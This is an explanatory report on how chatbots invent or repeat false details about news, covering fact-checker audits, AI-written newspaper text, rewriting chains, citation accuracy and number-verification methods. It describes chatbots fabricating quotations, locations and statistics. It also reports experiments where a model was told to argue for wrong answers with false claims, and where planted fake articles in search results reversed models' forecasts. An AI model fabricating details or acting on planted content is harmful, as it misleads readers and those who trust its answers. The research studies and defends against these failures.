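The rate at which chatbots repeated false claims jumped from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025. The chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the choice of claims to test probably matters a great deal. Differences between products were larger. Euronews (2025) reported that in August, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Inflection's Pi in 57%.

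NewsGuard now publishes the test quarterly. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). For the latest edition, which covers May 2026, NewsGuard again tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

Another test with NewsGuard's researchers had a more favourable result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes asking chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

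None of these percentages measures how often chatbots invent details, because the chatbots were repeating false claims that people or websites had already made. A chatbot can also debunk a rumour correctly but add an invented detail, and a test that covers only the rumour would count that reply as a success.

### Tools that answer from documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested what happens when a journalist supplies the sources. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They then put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them.

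The questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony in particular court cases. The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT could accept at most 100. One of the researchers checked the resulting 40 answers sentence by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, but these percentages come from very few answers. Gemini gave six faulty answers out of 15, and NotebookLM gave two out of 15. Gemini's faulty answers contained an average of four errors each.

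Several hallucinations contained fabricated quotations, but few errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document in ways its text didn't support, such as claiming that an article was "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, turning a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok into a statement of fact. In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an explanation absent from the document it cited.

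A dropped attribution can do as much damage as an invented number. Suppose the agency report on the ferry fire had quoted a union official who believed that managers ignored safety warnings. Using only words from the report, a model could write that managers ignored safety warnings, presenting an accusation as an established fact. A fact-checker who searched the report for the phrase would find it there.

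This result seems to conflict with the EBU audit, in which one in eight answers containing quotations had serious problems with the quotations. The tasks may explain the difference. Hagar and colleagues asked for arguments and legal reasoning, which give a model many opportunities to interpret. The EBU asked about a death toll and a pope's name, among other things, and the assistants had to find their own sources.

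### AI text in American newspapers

All these audits tested text that a chatbot wrote for the testers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* looked instead for AI text that newspapers had published. The researchers used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated.

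At three leading newspapers, Pangram flagged opinion pieces for AI use 6.4 times as often as news articles from the same months, of which it flagged only 0.71%. The gap ranged from 1.6 times at *The New York Times* to 10 times at *The Washington Post*. Most writers with flagged pieces were guests, such as politicians and executives, while Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of veteran columnists' work.

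These figures measure the use of AI, not how often the text was wrong. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text, and Pangram can't show what the model contributed to a mixed piece. A senator might have written every argument and asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar, or might have asked for 800 words on a subject and changed the opening. Only the second method gives the model much opportunity to invent a statistic. False positives probably explain little of the result, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release.

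In a later version of the study, the researchers checked for errors in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. In an article about its own history, one newspaper claimed to come out in print five days a week, when it came out twice a week.

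The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the two groups may differ in more than authorship. AI text is more common in small local newspapers, which may have fewer editors to catch a mistake. A newspaper that publishes a chatbot's draft without changes may also be less careful in general. A fairer comparison would match articles by newspaper and subject. The 41% also doesn't apply to the opinion pieces, because it comes from articles that Pangram had labelled as entirely AI-generated.

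A quotation that reads like AI text may still be genuine. In an article that Pangram judged to be human-written, one quotation about a grant for schools appeared to be AI-generated. The researchers think the reporter probably received it in that form. The speaker may have used a chatbot to prepare the statement and then approved it, which would make the quotation genuine even though a model wrote it.

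### Six cases

Three of the following cases come from a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. They knew the right answer from their own research, and they knew the replies were machine-written because they had requested them.

One question concerned a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. ChatGPT replied that it matched footage of a fire in a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, which the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024. The fire was real, but these details about it were wrong. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. If ChatGPT couldn't see the footage, it gave a specific location without knowing what the video showed.

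Another question was whether the British politician Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly answered that he hadn't, but falsely quoted Mamdani as saying the country had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok removed the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

The third case involved flags displayed in the English city of York. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the city council had published statements about the distress they caused. Gemini also wrote that some people saw the flags as "racist, exclusionary and rooted in imperialist history". Full Fact classed the claim about the council as false. The evidence that a model wrote the reply is again conclusive, but the wording could have come from a hoax that Gemini found online. Google also objected to the trial as a whole, because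 Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers. Google reported that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them.

The EBU audit provides two older cases with equally firm evidence of machine authorship. On 29 May 2025, the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The strike and the cited BBC articles were real, but the answer included a statement from a city council spokesperson and a phrase from the Unite union that the BBC could not find in those articles or anywhere else. In an instance of source drift, Perplexity also softened a real quotation from the union's leader, Sharon Graham, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

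In the same audit, the BBC asked ChatGPT whether to worry about bird flu. ChatGPT replied that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up prevention zones in which owners had to keep poultry indoors. In fact, prevention zones covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors. The BBC journalist who rated the answer noticed that the cited article did not contain the claim, which the toolkit lists as a fabricated fact. The answer might have led poultry owners in Shropshire to shut their birds in unnecessarily, and owners in counties it didn't name to assume that no rules applied.

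The last case is a published article, and the evidence that AI wrote it is much weaker. In the summer of 2025, the *Suncoast News* reported on a meeting of a board of commissioners. The researchers who studied American newspapers compared the article with a transcript and couldn't find most of its quotations. Many resembled what people had said but used different words. The only evidence that a model wrote the article is that Pangram labelled it as AI-generated. A reporter who reconstructed what people said from hurried notes could have produced the same kind of inexact quotations. The researchers stress that they don't accuse any journalist or newspaper of misconduct.

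### Who made the detail up

These cases show that chatbots add specific details to accounts of real events, even in reply to neutral questions, but they don't establish how common this is. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, but that count doesn't include correct answers, so it doesn't give an error rate. Errors also go unnoticed unless somebody can check them. The BBC, for example, could compare Perplexity's quotations with its own articles.

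It is often impossible to tell whether a person or a model made up a detail in published text. The New Mexico murder appeal is unusually clear because the lawyer admitted to using ChatGPT. Without such an admission, a detector can at best indicate that a model probably wrote the words. The person who published the ferry post might have invented the nurse and asked a model to describe her movingly, or the model might have invented her when asked for a moving post. The text could be identical in both cases, and a detector would then give it the same score.

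The prompt would settle the question, but usually only the user and the AI company have it. That makes an emotive post about a disaster harder to trace than a chatbot reply that a tester requested. A correction to a newspaper column may not help either, since it can give the right figure without explaining where the wrong one came from. Researchers could learn more if newspapers kept the prompts and drafts behind AI-assisted articles and checked them when they published corrections.

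### More fact-checks of pictures than of text

Full Fact's list also suggests that collections of AI errors under-record errors involving text. Of its 39 errors, 32 concern an image or a video, such as a fake photograph of a broken aircraft window that several models treated as real. The other seven include the quotation from Mamdani and the statement from York council. Full Fact tested the chatbots on claims it was already checking, so this balance reflects what its reporters chose to investigate and may differ at other fact-checkers.

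Fact-checkers have practical reasons to concentrate on pictures. A misleading photograph often has an original, and a reporter who finds it can show readers where and when it was taken. An invented number has no original, so to disprove the ferry post's claim of 37 safety warnings, a reporter would have to persuade the operator or an inspector to open their files.

Some of the text errors on the list were side remarks in replies to other questions. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that no such reports existed. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Gemini had copied this error, while Grok's quotation from Mamdani had no known source. Both replies answered the question correctly before adding the error,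 so a fact-checker who recorded only whether that answer was right would have missed both errors.

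## How invented details are believed, rewritten and reused

An invented detail in a chatbot's reply reaches one person. It can mislead many more if that person believes it and reposts it, if other people or models rewrite the post, and if a search tool later cites the rewritten version as a source. Researchers have studied these steps in separate experiments, most of which did not use emotional posts about the news.

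### Exact numbers as a sign of confidence

People tend to treat precision as a sign of knowledge. In 2012 Zhang and Schwarz reported that consumers consider an estimate more exact when it is given in finer units, so "365 days" seems more exact than "one year". The effect depended on people assuming the speaker was trying to be informative. In 2014 Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer reported that people judge how confident a speaker is partly by how precise the speaker's numbers are.

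This habit can mislead people who read AI-written text, since a language model can write "37 warnings" on no more evidence than "many warnings". But neither study used AI-written text or news about a disaster, so it is an extrapolation to say that the ferry post convinces more readers with "37 warnings" than with "many". An exact figure might also make a suspicious reader ask who did the counting.

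### Whether people notice false claims

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people can tell when an adviser is misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

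In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | Average starting confidence | Switched, adviser previously right | Switched, adviser previously wrong |
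|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | no | 95% | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answers became more cautious about an adviser with a bad record. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the adviser made no clear difference, because the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. People who read the post about the ferry fire seldom get such feedback, because they seldom learn the true number of warnings.

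In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, participants accepted 84% of true answers and 57% of false ones. By the fifth conversation, true answers no longer had an advantage. In the first experiment, participants by then accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones (82% against 76%), though that difference could be due to chance.

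Jones and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions explains the change. Participants felt sure of their answers to the questions in the early conversations, but the fifth conversation covered the question they felt least sure about, so they had little knowledge to test an argument against. In a fourth experiment, which used questions people felt sure about throughout, participants agreed with GPT-5 in the last conversation 78% of the time when its claims were true and 63% when they were false, a difference just short of statistical significance. They agreed with human advisers 65% of the time when the claims were true and only 33% when they were false.

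Conversation may also help people recognise the truth. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the supposed right answer. Hints changed fewer minds than conversations did (17% against 42%). Among people who got no feedback, false hints worked about as well as true ones in the first four rounds.

A reader of the ferry post does not know the operator's safety record and cannot question the writer, so both of these aids are missing. But the experiments forbade outside sources, and most participants were students working on puzzles. A news reader can look up the agency report, which mentions no warnings, although that does not prove there were none.

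### What repeated rewriting does to numbers

People do not always share what they believe. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model that promoted a conspiracy theory raised people's belief in it more than their willingness to post about it. When somebody does share a post, the next person may have a model summarise, translate or rephrase it.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a news article through a chain of 100 steps. They wrote the 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and included 26 details that they could track. They gave it to Google's Gemini 3 Flash with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

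On average about nine of the 26 details survived, and most of the losses came within the first 20 steps. Which details survived depended strongly on their type:

- The name of the city survived in every chain, and the $4.7 million cost and quantities such as the number of libraries usually survived too.
- Vote counts and dates survived in about a third of cases.
- Percentages, quotations and hedges mostly vanished, with half of them gone within one to three steps.

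If this pattern holds, a summary of the ferry post would be more likely to keep the 14 people hurt and the 37 warnings than any mention of where those figures came from, which a reader needs to check them. But the result comes from one article, in which the surviving amounts were also the main news. The percentages may have disappeared because they were background, not because models handle percentages differently.

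The texts shrank to about 50 words, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deleted details without replacing them. However, they counted only the 26 original details, so they could not have detected every addition. In separate tests, people who read relayed texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

Emotion also faded when the researchers relayed posts about a job change. The posts ranged from flat to wildly excited, and the most intense one fell from 6.8 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. If anger fades in the same way, later readers may see the 37 warnings in a calm paragraph that gives them less reason to be suspicious.

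A number can also survive with a new meaning. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short texts out of English and back up to 100 times. One BBC story concerned a lorry driver who received a fine after his load fell and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, Llama 3.1 8B changed it as follows:

| Round | What the 50,000 referred to |
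|---|---|
| original | the value of a wrecked car, in pounds |
| 2 | the most the damaged car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | a fine for a bus, in dollars |
| 50 | compensation for a bus, in dollars |
| 100 | compensation for a small car, in dollars |

By the 50th round, the story also included an explosion. A fact-checker who searched the last version for "50,000" would find that the original figure was still there but now described an event that never happened.

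Mohamed and colleagues measured how quickly the text lost facts by having another model check each version's claims against the original. Llama lost facts several times faster when translating through Thai than through French. When two models took turns translating the text through four other languages in each round, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Stricter instructions and less random word choice slowed the loss. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current systems would probably do better, especially in translation.

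The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast between these two studies. A model told to pass on the important parts can leave things out, while a model translating a text has to write something for every phrase, including those it has misunderstood. An earlier study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), also found that small biases can build up over repeated rewriting, but it tracked properties such as toxicity and length, not facts.

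A single rewrite usually keeps most of the meaning. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B rewrite true and false texts using several prompts, some asking for a paraphrase and others more open-ended. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in wording and meaning, and a human evaluation found that true texts generally remained true and false ones false. A paraphrase of the ferry post would therefore tend to keep its invented details. Similarity scores can't rule out small changes, though, because replacing 12 with 14 leaves nearly every word in place.

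### How hedges disappear

Careful early reports contain many hedges, such as "may", "appears to" and "according to". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a statement when rewriting it. They asked five models to paraphrase each of 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, or to rewrite it as if for *The New York Times*. A sixth model compared each new sentence with the original. The table shows how often it judged that the certainty had changed in either direction.

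| Model | Paraphrase | News version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% |

News style made every model less faithful. Claude and Gemini often adopted phrases from science journalism, such as "scientists have discovered", which present a tentative result as settled. In the same test, 23.9% of human-written news sentences about the findings also changed their certainty, but those writers had more context and different aims, so the comparison is rough.

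Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences. Larger models from the same companies also changed the certainty of many news versions (46% for GPT-5.4, 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash).

These judgements are subjective, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages. When 129 people compared pairs of sentences, they often disagreed about which was more certain, although the judging model matched their average view better than a typical participant did.

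Repeated rewriting made the problem worse in one of the two fields that Belem and colleagues studied. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with varying confidence, and all ten ended up moderately confident. The boldest texts, which used phrases such as "mathematical fact", became more cautious. The hedged texts became more confident, as in the other study. A responsible report in the first hours after a fire is also hedged, so relaying it could make it more confident too.

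None of these experiments measured what happens to "at least", which marks a minimum rather than doubt. A model could easily drop the phrase when shortening a text.

### False claims that return as reports

A rewrite can also add caution without removing the false detail. Suppose a second model turns the ferry post into "Some accounts say managers ignored 37 safety warnings". The new sentence does not endorse the claim, but it keeps every detail the next writer would need to repeat it.

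In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) tested this in a small simulation. Four models wrote short articles about 12 facts, using material that contained both a correct account and a false one. After two rounds, Liu split the simulation into two branches. In one, each new article drew partly on the previous round's AI-written articles. In the other, outside material replaced those articles. Each branch produced 96 articles in the last round.

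| Articles in the last round | Without earlier AI articles | With earlier AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |

Reusing AI articles made the false claim slightly more common, even though fewer articles endorsed it. The pattern was the same when a second model labelled the articles. Both changes are small, and six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi K2.6. The claim was also very common to begin with because most of the material supported the false account. The experiment is better evidence that a false detail can survive in articles that don't endorse it than of how much more common reuse makes it.

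Removing the detail from earlier articles did little to stop models from repeating it. In one test, the false claim was that a NASA briefing held in Washington had taken place in Houston. Liu replaced "Houston" in an earlier article with "one location", but the next model still wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston, because other material in its prompt contained the name. A website that corrected its article on the ferry fire would have the same problem if copies remained elsewhere.

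### How far AI-generated misinformation spreads

Data from real platforms cover a different kind of content, misleading posts on X that volunteers had flagged through Community Notes. In a 2025 study of these posts, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-generated misinformation tended to come from smaller accounts than other misinformation but was more likely to go viral.

Such misinformation is typically a deepfake, a realistic fake image or video. A volunteer may recognise a picture as AI-generated, but has little reason to mention AI when correcting a wrong death toll in ordinary prose. Posts like the ferry example are therefore likely to be missing from the sample or classed as conventional misinformation. The data also exclude misleading posts that nobody flagged, so they cannot show how widely unnoticed inventions spread.

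### Fabricated articles in search results

Once an invented detail is online, programs can retrieve it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied models that search recent news and forecast outcomes such as share prices and election results. For each question, the researchers wrote a fake news article about an invented event that favoured one outcome. The article included no instructions to the model and no forecast.

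Placing the fake article among the passages a model read reversed 82% of the opposing forecasts about shares and 74% of those about sports, politics and the economy. A real article in the same position changed far fewer decisions, probably because the fake one addressed the exact question. The comparison therefore does not show that models prefer false information.

Models rarely questioned the fabricated article when making a forecast. Simple systems that searched once gave the invented event as the reason for 95% of their forecasts, and only 6% of their explanations questioned whether it had happened. Asking models directly whether a passage was fake, one passage at a time, did not solve the problem, because they flagged 20% to 68% of the genuine passages as well as 92% to 100% of the fabricated articles.

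On average, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones. If one passage in 100 is fabricated, a model with these rates flags about 46 passages, of which 45 are genuine. An editor who discarded every flagged passage would lose nearly half of the real news. The models had no information about events after their training cutoff, so they could not use their existing knowledge to tell surprising news from invented news.

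When told that exactly one of five passages was fake, the models identified it 94% of the time, but an ordinary search doesn't come with that hint. A real article with a single altered fact, the study's closest match to a post that changes 12 people to 14, could also get past a filter that removed suspicious passages.

Systems that searched more thoroughly were more likely to find the fake article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search a news archive that contained the article. On questions about shares, the rebuilt systems found it in about 90% of runs, while a simple system that searched once found it in 17%. With the fake article in the archive, the two rebuilt systems reversed 63% and 74% of their opposing forecasts on political questions, while the simple system reversed 31%.

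Extra copies of the fake story helped it more when they differed from one another. Going from one article to eight similar ones raised the chance that a simple system found any of them from 21% to 28%. Four articles that described the same invented event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%. Ordinary rewriting can produce this variety without anyone planning it, as when one site covers the ferry fire as a safety story and another as a business story.

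### How copies come to look like confirmation

Several reports support a claim better than one does only if they have separate grounds for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that managers ignored 37 warnings. Suppose also that a reporter with separate access to the facts would be three times as likely to publish the claim if it were true as if it were false. The reader's odds start at 1 to 4, and each independent report multiplies them by 3:

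- after one report, the odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%
- after five independent reports, they are 243 to 4, a probability of about 98%
- after one report and four copies of it, they are still 3 to 4

A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be almost certain of a claim that is more likely false than true. Rewriting makes this mistake easier because five articles with different wording do not look like copies. The compilers who copied fictitious earthquakes from one catalogue to another created the same appearance of agreement by hand.

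In the Houston example, a model made this kind of mistake when it reported that "most community posts" gave Houston as the location. Most of the posts did, but only because Liu had supplied more copies of one false account than of the correct one for the experiment.

Several readers can also agree because they make the same wrong inference. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini arrange true fragments about real events into posts that hinted at unsupported rumours. Other models then read the posts and judged whether they supported the rumours. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

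One set of posts about the siege of a café in Sydney described people visible through the windows and gave a count of 13, but did not establish that all 13 were hostages. A model that read the posts concluded that "multiple sources indicate 13 hostages", although its sources were six posts from the same program.

Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on the same posts, then either took a majority vote or had another model review the five reports together with the posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% with both methods. The five runs share the same evidence and are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate investigations would be.

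The researchers built these posts to mislead, and arranging them carefully greatly increased acceptance. For rumours about the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, acceptance was 77% with the full method and 27% when a single prompt produced the posts. A user who asks for one angry post about a ferry does no such arranging, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

### The ferry post from reader to chatbot

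Suppose the user publishes the ferry post and a local website has a model summarise it. Two more sites rewrite the summary, and someone then asks a chatbot whether the ferry operator was negligent. The chatbot finds all three pages and answers that several reports describe 37 ignored warnings. Experiments support some parts of this scenario better than others.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
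|---|---|---|
| Readers believe the 37 warnings | People often accept false answers to puzzles when they are unsure and get no feedback | That they respond in the same way to an invented figure in a news post |
| Readers share the post | AI-generated misinformation flagged on X is more likely to go viral than other flagged posts | That this holds for text with an invented detail |
| The websites keep the number and lose the context | One model usually kept quantities from a news article and soon dropped hedges and quotations | That it would keep this number in this post |
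| The chatbot relies on the pages | Forecasting models usually follow a fabricated article placed in front of them | That a chatbot would find and trust pages that nobody wrote to answer its question |
| The copies look like separate reports | Models have described repeated or coordinated posts as what "most" posts or "multiple sources" reported | How often this happens with ordinary search results |

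The evidence is weakest for the sharing step, because it comes from platform data that seldom identify AI-written text. The evidence is strongest for the chatbot's reliance on what it reads, where results are similar across several current models and many kinds of question.

Even a quick correction of the kind Costello and colleagues tested would not remove these copies. If the user deleted the post the next day, the three websites would still carry the 37 warnings, with no link back to the original post.

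## Tying generated text to its sources

Keeping the 37 warnings out of the ferry post would be easier than removing them from every site that copied it. The simplest precaution is to instruct the model to be accurate, as in the truth constraint that Costello and colleagues tested, but this gives the model no information about the fire. Other methods supply the missing facts, check figures before a reader sees them, remove doubtful claims or retrain the model.

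### Searching before writing

With retrieval, a system finds documents about the request and puts them into the prompt. For the ferry post, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model decides that it needs to search and writes a query such as "ferry terminal fire injured".
2. A search engine returns several pages, including the agency report.
3. The system copies passages from those pages into the prompt.
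4. The model writes the post and adds links to the pages.

This helps with a knowledge gap because the model now predicts each word from a text that contains "at least 12". Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* by giving four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. When a model chose to search, they also had it answer the prompt with search switched off. Another model then rated how factual the answers were, on a scale up to 5.

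| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Factuality without search | Factuality with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |

Search helped three of the models, but Claude, which searched most often, did slightly worse with it. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because each model chose different prompts to search on. The ratings are also rough, since human raters came within one point of the judging model's rating only 67% to 77% of the time.

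Source drift can still occur with retrieval. If the model invented the 37 warnings and followed them with a link to the agency report, the link would make them look sourced. Retrieval also brings in any false claims on the pages it finds, including those in planted articles like the ones Zhang and Stadie tested.

### Whether the link supports the sentence

Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They split the search-based answers into claims and compared each claim with the pages the search had returned. The link directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Many other claims had support on a page that the answer linked elsewhere, or on one that the model had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support on any of the pages.

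Claims with no support at all would include both fabricated specifics and true facts that the model learned in training. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the link that followed them.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote research reports with links. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the specific facts in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the others fell in between.

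These figures may be too harsh. If a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers' program applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link, though it may have belonged to only some of them. A language model also judged whether each page supported the claim, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements.

More searching made the links less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At a limit of ten, GPT-5.4's share was already down to 46%. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. A short post about one fire needs few sources, so its writer could avoid much of this problem by giving the model only the agency report.

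Some links lead to pages that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented, while Amani and colleagues found 1% to 2%. Both figures are much smaller than the share of real pages that don't support the sentence citing them.

### Finding a fact and repeating it correctly

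The same model can score quite differently on tests of searching and of staying faithful to a document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google. In one test, models answer questions with a search tool. Another checks whether their long answers stay within a document they are given. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Search test | Document test |
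|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 54.7% |
| o3 | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 74.2% |

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the search score rose by 20 percentage points while the document score fell by 5. A new model can therefore be much better at closing knowledge gaps but no better at avoiding source drift. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores don't describe the latest ones.

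In the document test, judges score each answer as a whole rather than claim by claim. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the same test, explains that judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't address the request, so that a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. They then decide whether each remaining answer is grounded. A score of 69% means that about three in ten answers failed, and a single unsupported detail may have been enough to fail an answer.

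The documents in this test come from medicine, law, finance, retail and technology. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that were closer to persuasive writing. Of its 303 questions, 168 were debate questions on controversial subjects, and some of these were leading, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The researchers put the questions to search tools and to "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write a long report. In August 2025, five deep research tools gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the debate questions.

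The share of relevant statements unsupported by any of a tool's listed sources ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. The latter figure is hard to reconcile with the same audit's finding that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate. The figures combine the debate questions with questions from experts in fields such as meteorology, so they don't show whether one-sided answers contain more unsupported claims. Neither Narayanan Venkit and colleagues nor Onweller and colleagues asked a tool for an angry post, and even a leading question is still a request for information.

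### Locking the numbers

Retrieval can put a source's figure in the prompt, but it can't make the model copy it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes having an ordinary program check each figure before the reader sees it.

The method needs sources in a structured form, such as a database. For the ferry fire, somebody would first turn the agency report into a record with an identifier, the place and date, a description of what the number counts (people taken to hospital) and the value, 12. The model must then wrap every number it takes from a record in a tag that contains the record's identifier. The program that displays the post looks up the record and compares the two values:

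- If they match, the number appears with a mark that means "verified".
- If they don't, it appears with a warning.
- If the number has no tag, it appears without a mark.

If the model tagged 14 with the hospital record's identifier, the reader would see a warning. The 37 has no record, so it could never get a mark. The model can't add a mark by writing "verified", because only the display program adds marks. Solatorio proves that every marked number matches a record under the chosen rule, which follows almost directly from how the program works.

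The developer or the data provider chooses that rule. It can require an exact match, allow rounding or accept equivalents such as "12K" for 12,000. It can also accept a number within a set distance of the true value if the text includes a word such as "about". With a tolerance of 3%, "about 80" would pass for the 78 deaths in Quetta, because the permitted range is 75.7 to 80.3, but a plain "80" would not. With a tolerance of 20%, "about 14" would pass for the ferry terminal's 12. A strict rule, however, can flag correctly rounded figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, the exact rule put a warning on the Philippines' economic growth of 5.69% because the database gave it as 5.69201612823412%.

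Rules of this kind can't catch a correct figure used in a false statement. The program compares only the number with the record, so it would mark the 12 in both "The fire killed 12 people" and "12 people are in hospital because managers ignored safety warnings". The post could also drop "at least" without losing the mark. As Solatorio acknowledges, the method doesn't cover reasoning or non-numeric facts, so it wouldn't check the nurse. Solatorio also acknowledges that readers may take a mark as approval of the whole statement.

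The first reports of a fire are rarely in a database. If a model had to fill in the record from the agency's prose, it could enter the wrong number, such as 14, and the program would then verify it. The verification marks would also probably disappear when the user copied the post to another site. Solatorio demonstrates the method on World Bank statistics but reports no systematic test of how reliably models tag their numbers.

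### Deleting doubtful claims

A system can also remove the claims with the lowest confidence scores, but it is hard to decide where to set the cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to set it so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability, such as 80%. They adapted their method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that puts a known limit on how often a model's output is wrong.

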